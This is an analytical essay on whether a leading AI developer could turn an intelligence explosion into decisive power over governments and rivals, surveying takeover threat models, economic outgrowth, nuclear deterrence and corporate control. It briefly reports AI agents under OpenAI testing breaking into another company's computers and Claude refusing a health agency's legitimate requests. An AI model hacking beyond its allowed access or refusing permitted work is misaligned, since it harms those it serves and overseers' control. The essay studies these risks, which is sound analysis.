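A computing bottleneck would not necessarily stop the leader from pulling far ahead. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the coup report, uses a formula in which computing power is a moderately strong constraint. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. Progress could not accelerate without limit, but at that speed a three-month lead would equal seven and a half years of progress at today's pace.

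Training time could limit the leader more. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation needed a full run, a project three months ahead would be one generation ahead, however many researchers it had. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, though nobody knows how much those methods can achieve.

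Software progress may also have depended on growing computers in a way that the estimates of r don't capture. The transformer, for instance, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to bigger computers, in which case r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Alternatively, developers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected larger computers, and would otherwise have found different ones.

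### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) is the most careful attempt to judge the loop as it now stands. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. The paper's term for this is self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

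The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is taken to be 1. The second is how much more efficient software raises a model's abilities, which is about 6.5 points on the ECI for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Nobody has measured the third, which is how much research effort rises with each ECI point, but it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

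Cunningham and colleagues assess how close the industry is to the threshold by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for experienced programmers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The economists think even fourfold is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

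The margin is smaller than it looks, because the threshold depends on the estimate of software progress. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of a tripling, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop already passes. Using another of their estimates, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

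An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and the loop appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent by August. But models still fail at some of this work. GPT-6 Astra cannot solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

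If AI is good at only some of the work, a lead might grow for a while and then shrink. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing power needed for that step, the whole method becomes only twice as efficient. The leader gets this gain first, the follower gets it a few months later, and both are then limited by the other step. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a growth spurt, which gives the leader time to use its advantage but doesn't make the advantage permanent.

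They also separate the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can in mathematics, coding and much of AI research, but not in biology or politics. So the leader could be years ahead at designing algorithms and only months ahead at most other things, unless its better algorithms included one that learned quickly from little data.

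### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Crossing the threshold would start an acceleration, but the singularity requires that acceleration to last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect it to last. Many things grow explosively for a time and then level off. One well-known model from 1960 predicted that world population would reach infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad says the claim that growth will carry machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

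He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the slow fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer. AI researchers would face the same increasing difficulty. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the trend known as Moore's law, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

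Bottlenecks and physical limits would slow progress further. If AI cannot speed up one-tenth of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, much as Hanson argued about a mind's modules. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the width of an atom, and pushing more power through them risks overheating.

Thorstad also doubts that better computers bring proportionate gains in intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains.

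These points undermine Bostrom's worked example, which relies on the historical rate at which computing power doubled. Thorstad answers that hardware doubled, not intelligence, and that the effort behind the doubling was far from constant. With those corrections, machines have become harder to improve, and Bostrom's own equation would not give even exponential growth.

He is just as critical of Chalmers, who supports his proportionality thesis by noting that Turing designed the computer, though he was not so different from an average person. This is only one case, from a time when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was without designing a computer.

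Thorstad is right about Bostrom's history, which makes the example much weaker evidence. His broader argument is less secure, because ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1. The estimates of r already include the growing difficulty, in the term β. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, so r was about 5. The figure counts spending on equipment as well as researchers, so it would be lower for researchers alone, but the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find does not suggest that progress would fizzle out.

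Progress in chips did not become explosive because transistors do not do research, so Thorstad's doubts about intelligence are the more serious objection. Chan and his co-authors assume that a gain in training efficiency adds proportionately to the effective research staff, but they concede that this is questionable. The assumption is safer for gains that reduce the compute needed to run AI, because doubling that efficiency doubles the number of copies that can run, even if the copies are no more intelligent.

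Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate is now METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, which doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months more recently. On the ECI, though, the same models' scores have risen almost linearly. Whether progress counts as exponential therefore depends on the scale, and neither scale directly measures how well a model can improve its successor.

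Forethought replies that physical limits may be far away. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient after AI takes over AI research. That would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The range is an assumption, but the tenfold acceleration that Chan and his co-authors describe would need a gain of only a few hundred times, so a leader could finish its sprint long before reaching those limits.

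If Thorstad is right, rivals would have time to compete, as Bostrom says they would in a slow takeoff. A single project could still win, but it would need some advantage besides starting first.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

The argument so far has mostly been about software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes explosions by how much of AI development AI itself improves. In a software intelligence explosion, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods and runs on existing chips. In the next type, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it also increases the production of chips, which means building factories, power stations and the machines that go in them.

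The software type suits a single project best. The company already has the model, computers and staff, and it can use what it finds without a supplier's consent. Chan and colleagues note that a better system can start work on its successor almost immediately, whereas hardware takes years to manufacture and install. Outsiders might not know it was happening, because existing reporting rules poorly cover the internal use of unreleased systems.

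A developer would need other companies' help to extend its lead through better chip designs. Most AI developers do not make their own chips, and nearly all the most advanced chips are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A developer whose AI invented a far better chip would have to show the design to a manufacturer that also works for its competitors, then wait for production. It could try to buy all the output, but the manufacturer or its government could refuse.

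A full-stack explosion would involve far more people, because somebody has to mine the materials, generate the electricity, and approve and put up the buildings. Any of them could refuse, or ask for a share of what the AI produces. Local opponents with no AI of their own stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A country that was behind in software but good at building factories might also gain on the leader.

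Hardware could still widen a lead, because a company with the best model can earn more, attract more investment and buy more chips, which help it build the next model. This loop already operates, though more slowly than one confined to software would. The loop also depends on customers, so a project that hid its best system would lose the income that pays for its growth, as Hanson pointed out.

An intelligence explosion could begin with improvements to software and later need more hardware. If labour cannot replace large experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's less favourable estimate implies, the leading company's AI researchers would soon run out of computing power to test their ideas. The company would then need chipmakers, electricity suppliers and governments again, and they could set terms before its lead had grown very far.

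## Whether a lead in AI could become power over everyone else

Whoever owns the best AI still has to turn it into weapons, wealth or influence before rivals catch up or intervene. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires complete domination, which is very hard to achieve. The United States has the world's largest economy and most expensive armed forces, yet it has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

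### How long a lead would have to be

In Christiano's slow takeoff, many competitors advance together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's description of the future, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

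Kokotajlo supports this by imagining wars between states from different decades. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when steamships with iron hulls arrived, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead wins about nine games in ten. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 had a lead of that size over the entire world of 1910. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. But the great powers were never 30 years apart, and they kept one another in check.

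If a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, a shorter one should be enough when progress is faster. At ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, three years would bring as much change as 30 did then. At a hundred times the speed, less than four months would. At those speeds, half a year, roughly the current gap between the best American and Chinese models, would equal 5 to 50 years of industrial progress. (Kokotajlo's post gives 15 to 150, which does not follow from his own multipliers.) A half-year lead would equal a 30-year one only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. A lead of seven weeks, the median time that recent models have spent in first place, would require progress more than 200 times as fast.

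Kokotajlo also answered Hanson's objection that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world. He argued that a project doesn't have to, because it can use its own secret discoveries along with everything others publish, so it needs only to have more secrets than any rival. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" and live on investors' or government money. Leaks would not speed up a hundredfold, because the people who leak and spy would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy is much harder to seal than one AI project.

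A few months later he found a serious mistake in this argument. He had measured leads sometimes in secret ideas and sometimes in years. Suppose a field discovers ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, its rivals can discover those 30 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

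Kokotajlo pictures two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If a strong wind, representing published research, provides most of the push to both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. He concludes that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

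He withdrew the argument but kept parts of it. He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would be enough during such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are common. He also thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. It would take over the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods rather than by fighting the American army, and by then its own AI might have taken over the corporation.

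Followers learn less from the leader's papers than they did in 2019, because in 2023 OpenAI stopped publishing the main details of how it builds its best models. But Chinese developers now give away models that are only months behind the leader's, which helps everyone else.

Even the part Kokotajlo kept is open to doubt, because the wars he imagines are between fully equipped armed forces. Germany in 1939 had thousands of aircraft, trained crews, and factories to replace lost planes. A laboratory with designs from 30 years in the future would start with none of these. Winning a war is also easier than ruling afterwards. American forces were far better equipped than the Taliban, but when they left Afghanistan after 20 years, the Taliban were back in power.

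### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from the summer of 1945 until August 1949 but did not take over the world. One reason is the inhibitions on Bostrom's list. Another is that it had less usable power than the word "monopoly" suggests.

In mid-1947 the United States had about a dozen atomic bombs, and trained teams had to assemble each one before use. The country had cut its armed forces from about 12 million to about 1.5 million. If the United States had attacked, the Soviet army could have retaliated by overrunning much of western Europe. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across eastern Europe, or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Americans responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

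According to the blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, several American hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war while the United States had the advantage, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The essay extends the period of American advantage to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first had bombs but no good way to deliver them to America. It quotes Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objecting, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

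The Americans also believed they had more time. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, which Washington had not yet confirmed, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expects its lead to last for years has little reason to do anything terrible with it now.

Some of these restraints would be weaker with AI. Software takes minutes to copy, although factories would still have to build any weapons it designs. If a leader could disarm its rivals without killing anyone, as Bostrom imagines, Eisenhower's objection would no longer apply. A system far ahead at hacking might also improve its successors and disrupt a rival's research at the same time, whereas atomic bombs neither helped design better bombs nor slowed Soviet physicists.

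The leader in AI would start from a worse position than the United States did in 1945 in one respect, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while China and Russia have them today. The leader might also misjudge how long its lead would last, as the CIA did with the American nuclear monopoly, because rivals can hide their best models too.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader in AI might not need a war to gain power over everyone else, because its economy could outgrow theirs. Suppose that an actor produces 1 per cent of world output, roughly as much as the Netherlands, and doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. These growth rates are assumptions, not forecasts. After *t* years the ratio of the actor's output to everyone else's is (1/99) × (2/1.03)^*t*, so the two are equal after about 6.9 years. The actor's share of world output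 is 7 per cent after three years, 22 per cent after five, 51 per cent after seven and 89 per cent after ten.

The result depends on the gap in growth rates. If the actor grew by 10 per cent a year, as China did in its best decades, it would need 70 years to reach half. If, after the third year, the rest of the world also learned to double its output every year, the actor's share would stay at 7 per cent.

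In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains why such a gap might open. Countries at the technological frontier now grow at similar rates, partly because money cannot quickly buy more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. In Davidson's simple model, output *Y* follows

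Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is the same for everyone. Take two separate economies, one with 60 per cent of world output that grows by 6 per cent a year at first, and one with 40 per cent that grows by 4 per cent. The larger has 69 per cent of the total after ten years, 86 per cent after 15 and 93 per cent after 16.

Trade changes this result, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half on its own if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output grew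 eightfold.

A country with more than half of world output could in theory stop trading with the rest. Output would fall everywhere, because no country makes everything it needs, but Davidson argues that if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still produce more than the others combined. This assumes that every country loses the same share, and a United States without ASML's machines and TSMC's factories might well lose a larger share than the countries that have them.

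Davidson himself worries most about the spread of technology. AI that can think but not do physical work is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI would therefore end up telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would build more robots in Germany, where the German government could tax them. If several American companies were competing to sell the AI, the Germans might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making enormous amounts of money abroad. Davidson thinks it might block sales to authoritarian countries, extending today's controls on chips, or block sales abroad if a small group had already seized power at home.

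In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter, evidently Kokotajlo, objected that copying happens at human speed. If the leader advances a hundred times as fast as normal and German engineers take a year to copy a product, their copy will be behind by a century of normal progress. Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too, either Chinese or rented from an American company. He conceded that in a very fast takeoff, AI that was six months behind might be too weak to help. But software progress must eventually reach limits, and followers would soon after have AI about as good as the leader's. If it would still take years to fill the world with robots at that point, the followers could catch up.

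Davidson and the commenter therefore disagree mainly about manufacturing. The commenter expects robot production to grow rapidly while the leader still has the only superintelligence. Davidson doubts that it would happen so quickly, and points out that companies such as ASML could wait six months and do business with the second-placed developer instead. The commenter thinks the leader would find a way around ASML, for example by buying it or hiring away its staff.

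A single company would find it harder than a country to turn a lead in AI into power over everyone else, though it could keep its secrets more easily. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its machines would have to double in number every month to overtake the rest of the world (2⁹ = 512). Davidson estimated that soon after AI reached human level, robots and factories would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided he should have assumed the much better AI that would exist at the end of a software explosion. This raised his estimate of the company's chances, but he still thinks it would probably fail.

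A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first built industry on a large scale in space could be impossible to compete with. But Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of space, since other countries would know how much they stood to lose.

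### When everyone depends on one company

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes a route to power that could begin without any new factories. She starts from the fact that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair weaknesses before someone else's AI exploits them. Auditors may soon need it to catch fraud, and police may need it to stop killer drones. Eventually every army will depend on it.

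This is tolerable as long as several suppliers are about equally good, as they are now. Cotra thinks that could change once AI does AI research as well as people do, because a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in ability. No other system could then check the leader's. If the leader were Anthropic, she writes, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

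The company could then sell the police and the armed forces AI that was loyal to the company, or keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American military. These two ways of gaining power resemble those in the coup report.

Both ways require a fast takeoff, as Cotra says. Selling to the government avoids the need for secret factories, but armies take years to adopt new equipment, and a six-month lead could end before soldiers finished training. (In the 80,000 Hours story, Apex needs about six years, though it has close rivals throughout.) Building weapons in secret would avoid this delay, but it requires materials, workshops and test sites that a government could notice. The company's best chance would be a crisis in which officials feared a foreign rival enough to install the company's systems quickly and with little checking.

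Keeping several companies level would prevent one from turning its lead into power over everyone else, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify that companies follow both rules.

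The rule about selling would remove the secret advantage, but it would also put the most capable hacking tools, such as Mythos, on the open market. Governments might prefer to keep such models for themselves. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thinks governments are much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the companies.

### Experiments take time

Any route to power that involves new weapons or machines requires someone to test them. Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that this would slow even a superintelligence. Luuk breaks a fast catastrophe into a chain of six steps.

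Luuk describes a chain of conditions that, if all were met, would be enough for a fast catastrophe. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must either already have the knowledge it needs or get it quickly, which means in anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. It must then use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, such as weapons or infrastructure. The knowledge and control together must make it capable of catastrophe, and it must use that capability. Luuk does not claim that the chain is necessary for a catastrophe, so breaking it would not rule out a slower one.

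He thinks the chain usually breaks where the system has to learn something new about the physical world. In his model, the chance that the next experiment succeeds is

π = β + (1 − β)r

where *r* is the share of available ideas that are any good and β is the chance that the researcher spots the best one instead of picking at random. If one idea in ten is good, a researcher with a β of 0.1 picks a good one 19 per cent of the time. A superintelligence with a β of 0.9 does so 91 per cent of the time and is therefore almost five times as fast. But if every experiment takes a month, ten discoveries in a row still take it about 11 months.

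Luuk's simulations show the same pattern. When each test took 100 times as long, even a system that always chose the best experiment needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. He adds that a correct idea can take decades to confirm. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

The conclusion is largely built into the model, because a smarter system in it can choose better experiments but cannot make any of them shorter. A real system might design a quicker test, get the same information from old data, or rent thousands of laboratories at once, as Davidson's critic suggested. Luuk says the simulations illustrate his argument and do not describe real AI systems, and that they leave out competition between projects.

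In a race, how much a delay matters depends on its length relative to the lead. Eleven months is slow by Luuk's definition, but a leader two years ahead could take that long and still finish before its rival started. If the leader were only six months ahead, a rival would probably start the same process before the leader finished. Slow experiments would delay the rival too, so the lead would still be six months, but the leader would make only a handful of discoveries in that time.

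Luuk accepts that his argument is weaker where everything happens on computers. Hacking, moving money and taking over cloud services need no laboratory, and a system can try thousands of approaches in a day. Here he relies on compulsory approvals, such as a second person's signature or a physical key. When he added ten of these to a simulated digital task, the superintelligence's speed advantage over an ordinary researcher fell from 8.6 to 2.8 times. Approvals would work less well against a company that ran the systems itself, because the company would appoint the people who gave them.

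### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Even a country that produced nine-tenths of the world's output might not be able to give orders to the rest. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection in an exchange with Davidson, who posted it in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States dominates neither, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. One reply in the discussion was that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to disable those weapons.

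According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, nuclear deterrence requires that a country's leaders be able and willing to retaliate, that some of their weapons survive a first strike, and that the retaliation hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. To overpower a nuclear-armed country, a leader in AI would have to remove at least one of these conditions, for example by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building a missile defence that let nothing through.

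Even a nearly perfect defence against nuclear retaliation would not be good enough. If 100 warheads survived a first strike and the defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one independently, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such defences even if a superintelligence designed them. In response to confident predictions either way, they say that people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

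Rivals could also try to stop the leading country. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. They accept that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, and they argue that other countries would therefore attack its AI programme before it got that far, with hackers or missiles. Data centres are large and vulnerable, so the threat is credible, and a government that expects such an attack should not try to pull far ahead.

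Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney answered that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Rendall and colleagues share some of their doubts. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking China or the United States, both nuclear powers, over work that looks harmless from outside. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act.

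Timing is the hardest part of a preventive attack. Suppose a government considers domination by its rival exactly as bad as nuclear war. It should attack only if the chance that the rival would otherwise dominate, multiplied by the chance that the attack prevents this, is greater than the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If it puts the first chance at 10 per cent and the second at 50 per cent, a war risk of more than 5 per cent is too high. Early in a takeoff, the government would put the chance of domination low because nobody is sure what is happening. By the time that chance is high, an attack may be unlikely to work, because the rival's AI could be guarding the computers it runs on and the rival could have copied the model to places nobody can find.

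Governments do sometimes accept such risks. Rendall and his co-authors point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, adds to the danger because China claims it. War could also start by mistake. Inspectors can't count an AI model's abilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could both believe they were ahead.

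This is the second of three risks that the authors see in a race to superintelligence. The first is that the United States might lose, and the third is that haste would leave nobody in control of the winner's superintelligence. They use all three to argue against Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build a lead and then use part of it to make AI safe. His plan assumes that China would not attack while it was falling behind, and that the United States could afterwards intimidate or disarm China without unbearable losses.

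Rendall and his co-authors see no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could persuade China to start. They recommend that governments share research on AI safety even with rivals, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This would make accidents less likely, but it would not reassure a rival that feared domination. To do that, the leading country would have to show how far it had got and what it was building, which would mean giving up much of the secrecy that protects its lead.

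## Whether the builders control their systems and companies today

To overpower its government, a company has to act as one, and its AI has to do what the company intends. These are the fourth and fifth assumptions of the usual story. Nobody can test them on a superintelligence yet, but three recent episodes show how far they hold for today's most advanced AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within days. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought over who decides how the military may use an AI model. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that the agents were its own.

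### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. On paper, they had the authority to do so. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the charity's directors still controlled its commercial arm. Their legal duty was to the charity's mission rather than to investors, and a majority of them could remove the chief executive at any time.

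OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they had little other power. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied the computers, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

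OpenAI's staff built the system, Altman directed the work, and the board had the legal right to stop him. It could use that right only if the staff and Microsoft went along, because if the staff left, the board would have little left to govern.

The staff's threat to leave worked because OpenAI could not build its next model without them. "AI-Enabled Coups" points out that a walkout would matter far less if AI systems did most of the research. The dispute would then be over who controlled the computers and whose orders the system accepted. If the system put the board's orders above the chief executive's, the board could dismiss him more easily than OpenAI's board could in 2023, but if it put his first, the board would have effectively no power over him.

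A law firm concluded after a review in March 2024 that OpenAI's directors had acted within their authority when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct had not required it, and he rejoined the board. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, one of the Foundation's committees can stop the release of a model on safety grounds.

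Those agreements give two public officials a say they lacked in 2023, which is an improvement. But the right to remove the company's leaders is much the same as the one the old board tried to use, and when OpenAI restructured, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Nobody will know how well the new rules work until a director uses them against the wishes of the staff and the largest investors.

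### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute that Stead and Hobbs called a warning shot began as a contract negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It still barred lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that existing law did not account for what AI would make possible. Neither side disputes these facts, which come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

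On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other suppliers would never claim a veto over the Department. He gave them three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, noted that these threats were inconsistent, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

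Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The day after Hegseth signed the first designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

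Evidence in court showed that Anthropic could not disable or alter Claude during a military operation, although the case against the company rested at first on the claim that it could. Anthropic supplies a finished model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before they use it. The company cannot change the model, shut it down or see what military users ask. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them or detecting violations.

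Anthropic therefore built the system, while the Department directed it and could stop using it at any time. Anthropic could not stop a copy once it had delivered it. It had much less control than a maker who decides what happens next, and this came about through an ordinary sale, with no theft or coup.

### What the courts decided

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one of the two designations, along with Hegseth's order to contractors, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. She left the Department free to choose another supplier.

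A month later Anthropic lost the other case, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains why the results differ. The majority read the second law as covering any supplier whose product might fail the military, whatever the supplier's intentions. The dissenting judge thought it required malice, as the first law does.

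By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on an incident in which Claude refused requests from researchers at a health agency, although the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had fixed the problem.

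The two judges in the majority had explained their worry at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas saying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". They were doubting the fifth assumption, and their doubt applies equally to the models the Department bought instead, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI of its kind.

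The government's argument about who should decide is stronger. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but complains that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Unlike Amodei, the president was elected. But the two restrictions had been in the Department's terms from the start, and the Department was free to buy from someone else. Doing so would have answered Blanche's objection without the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor in the country.

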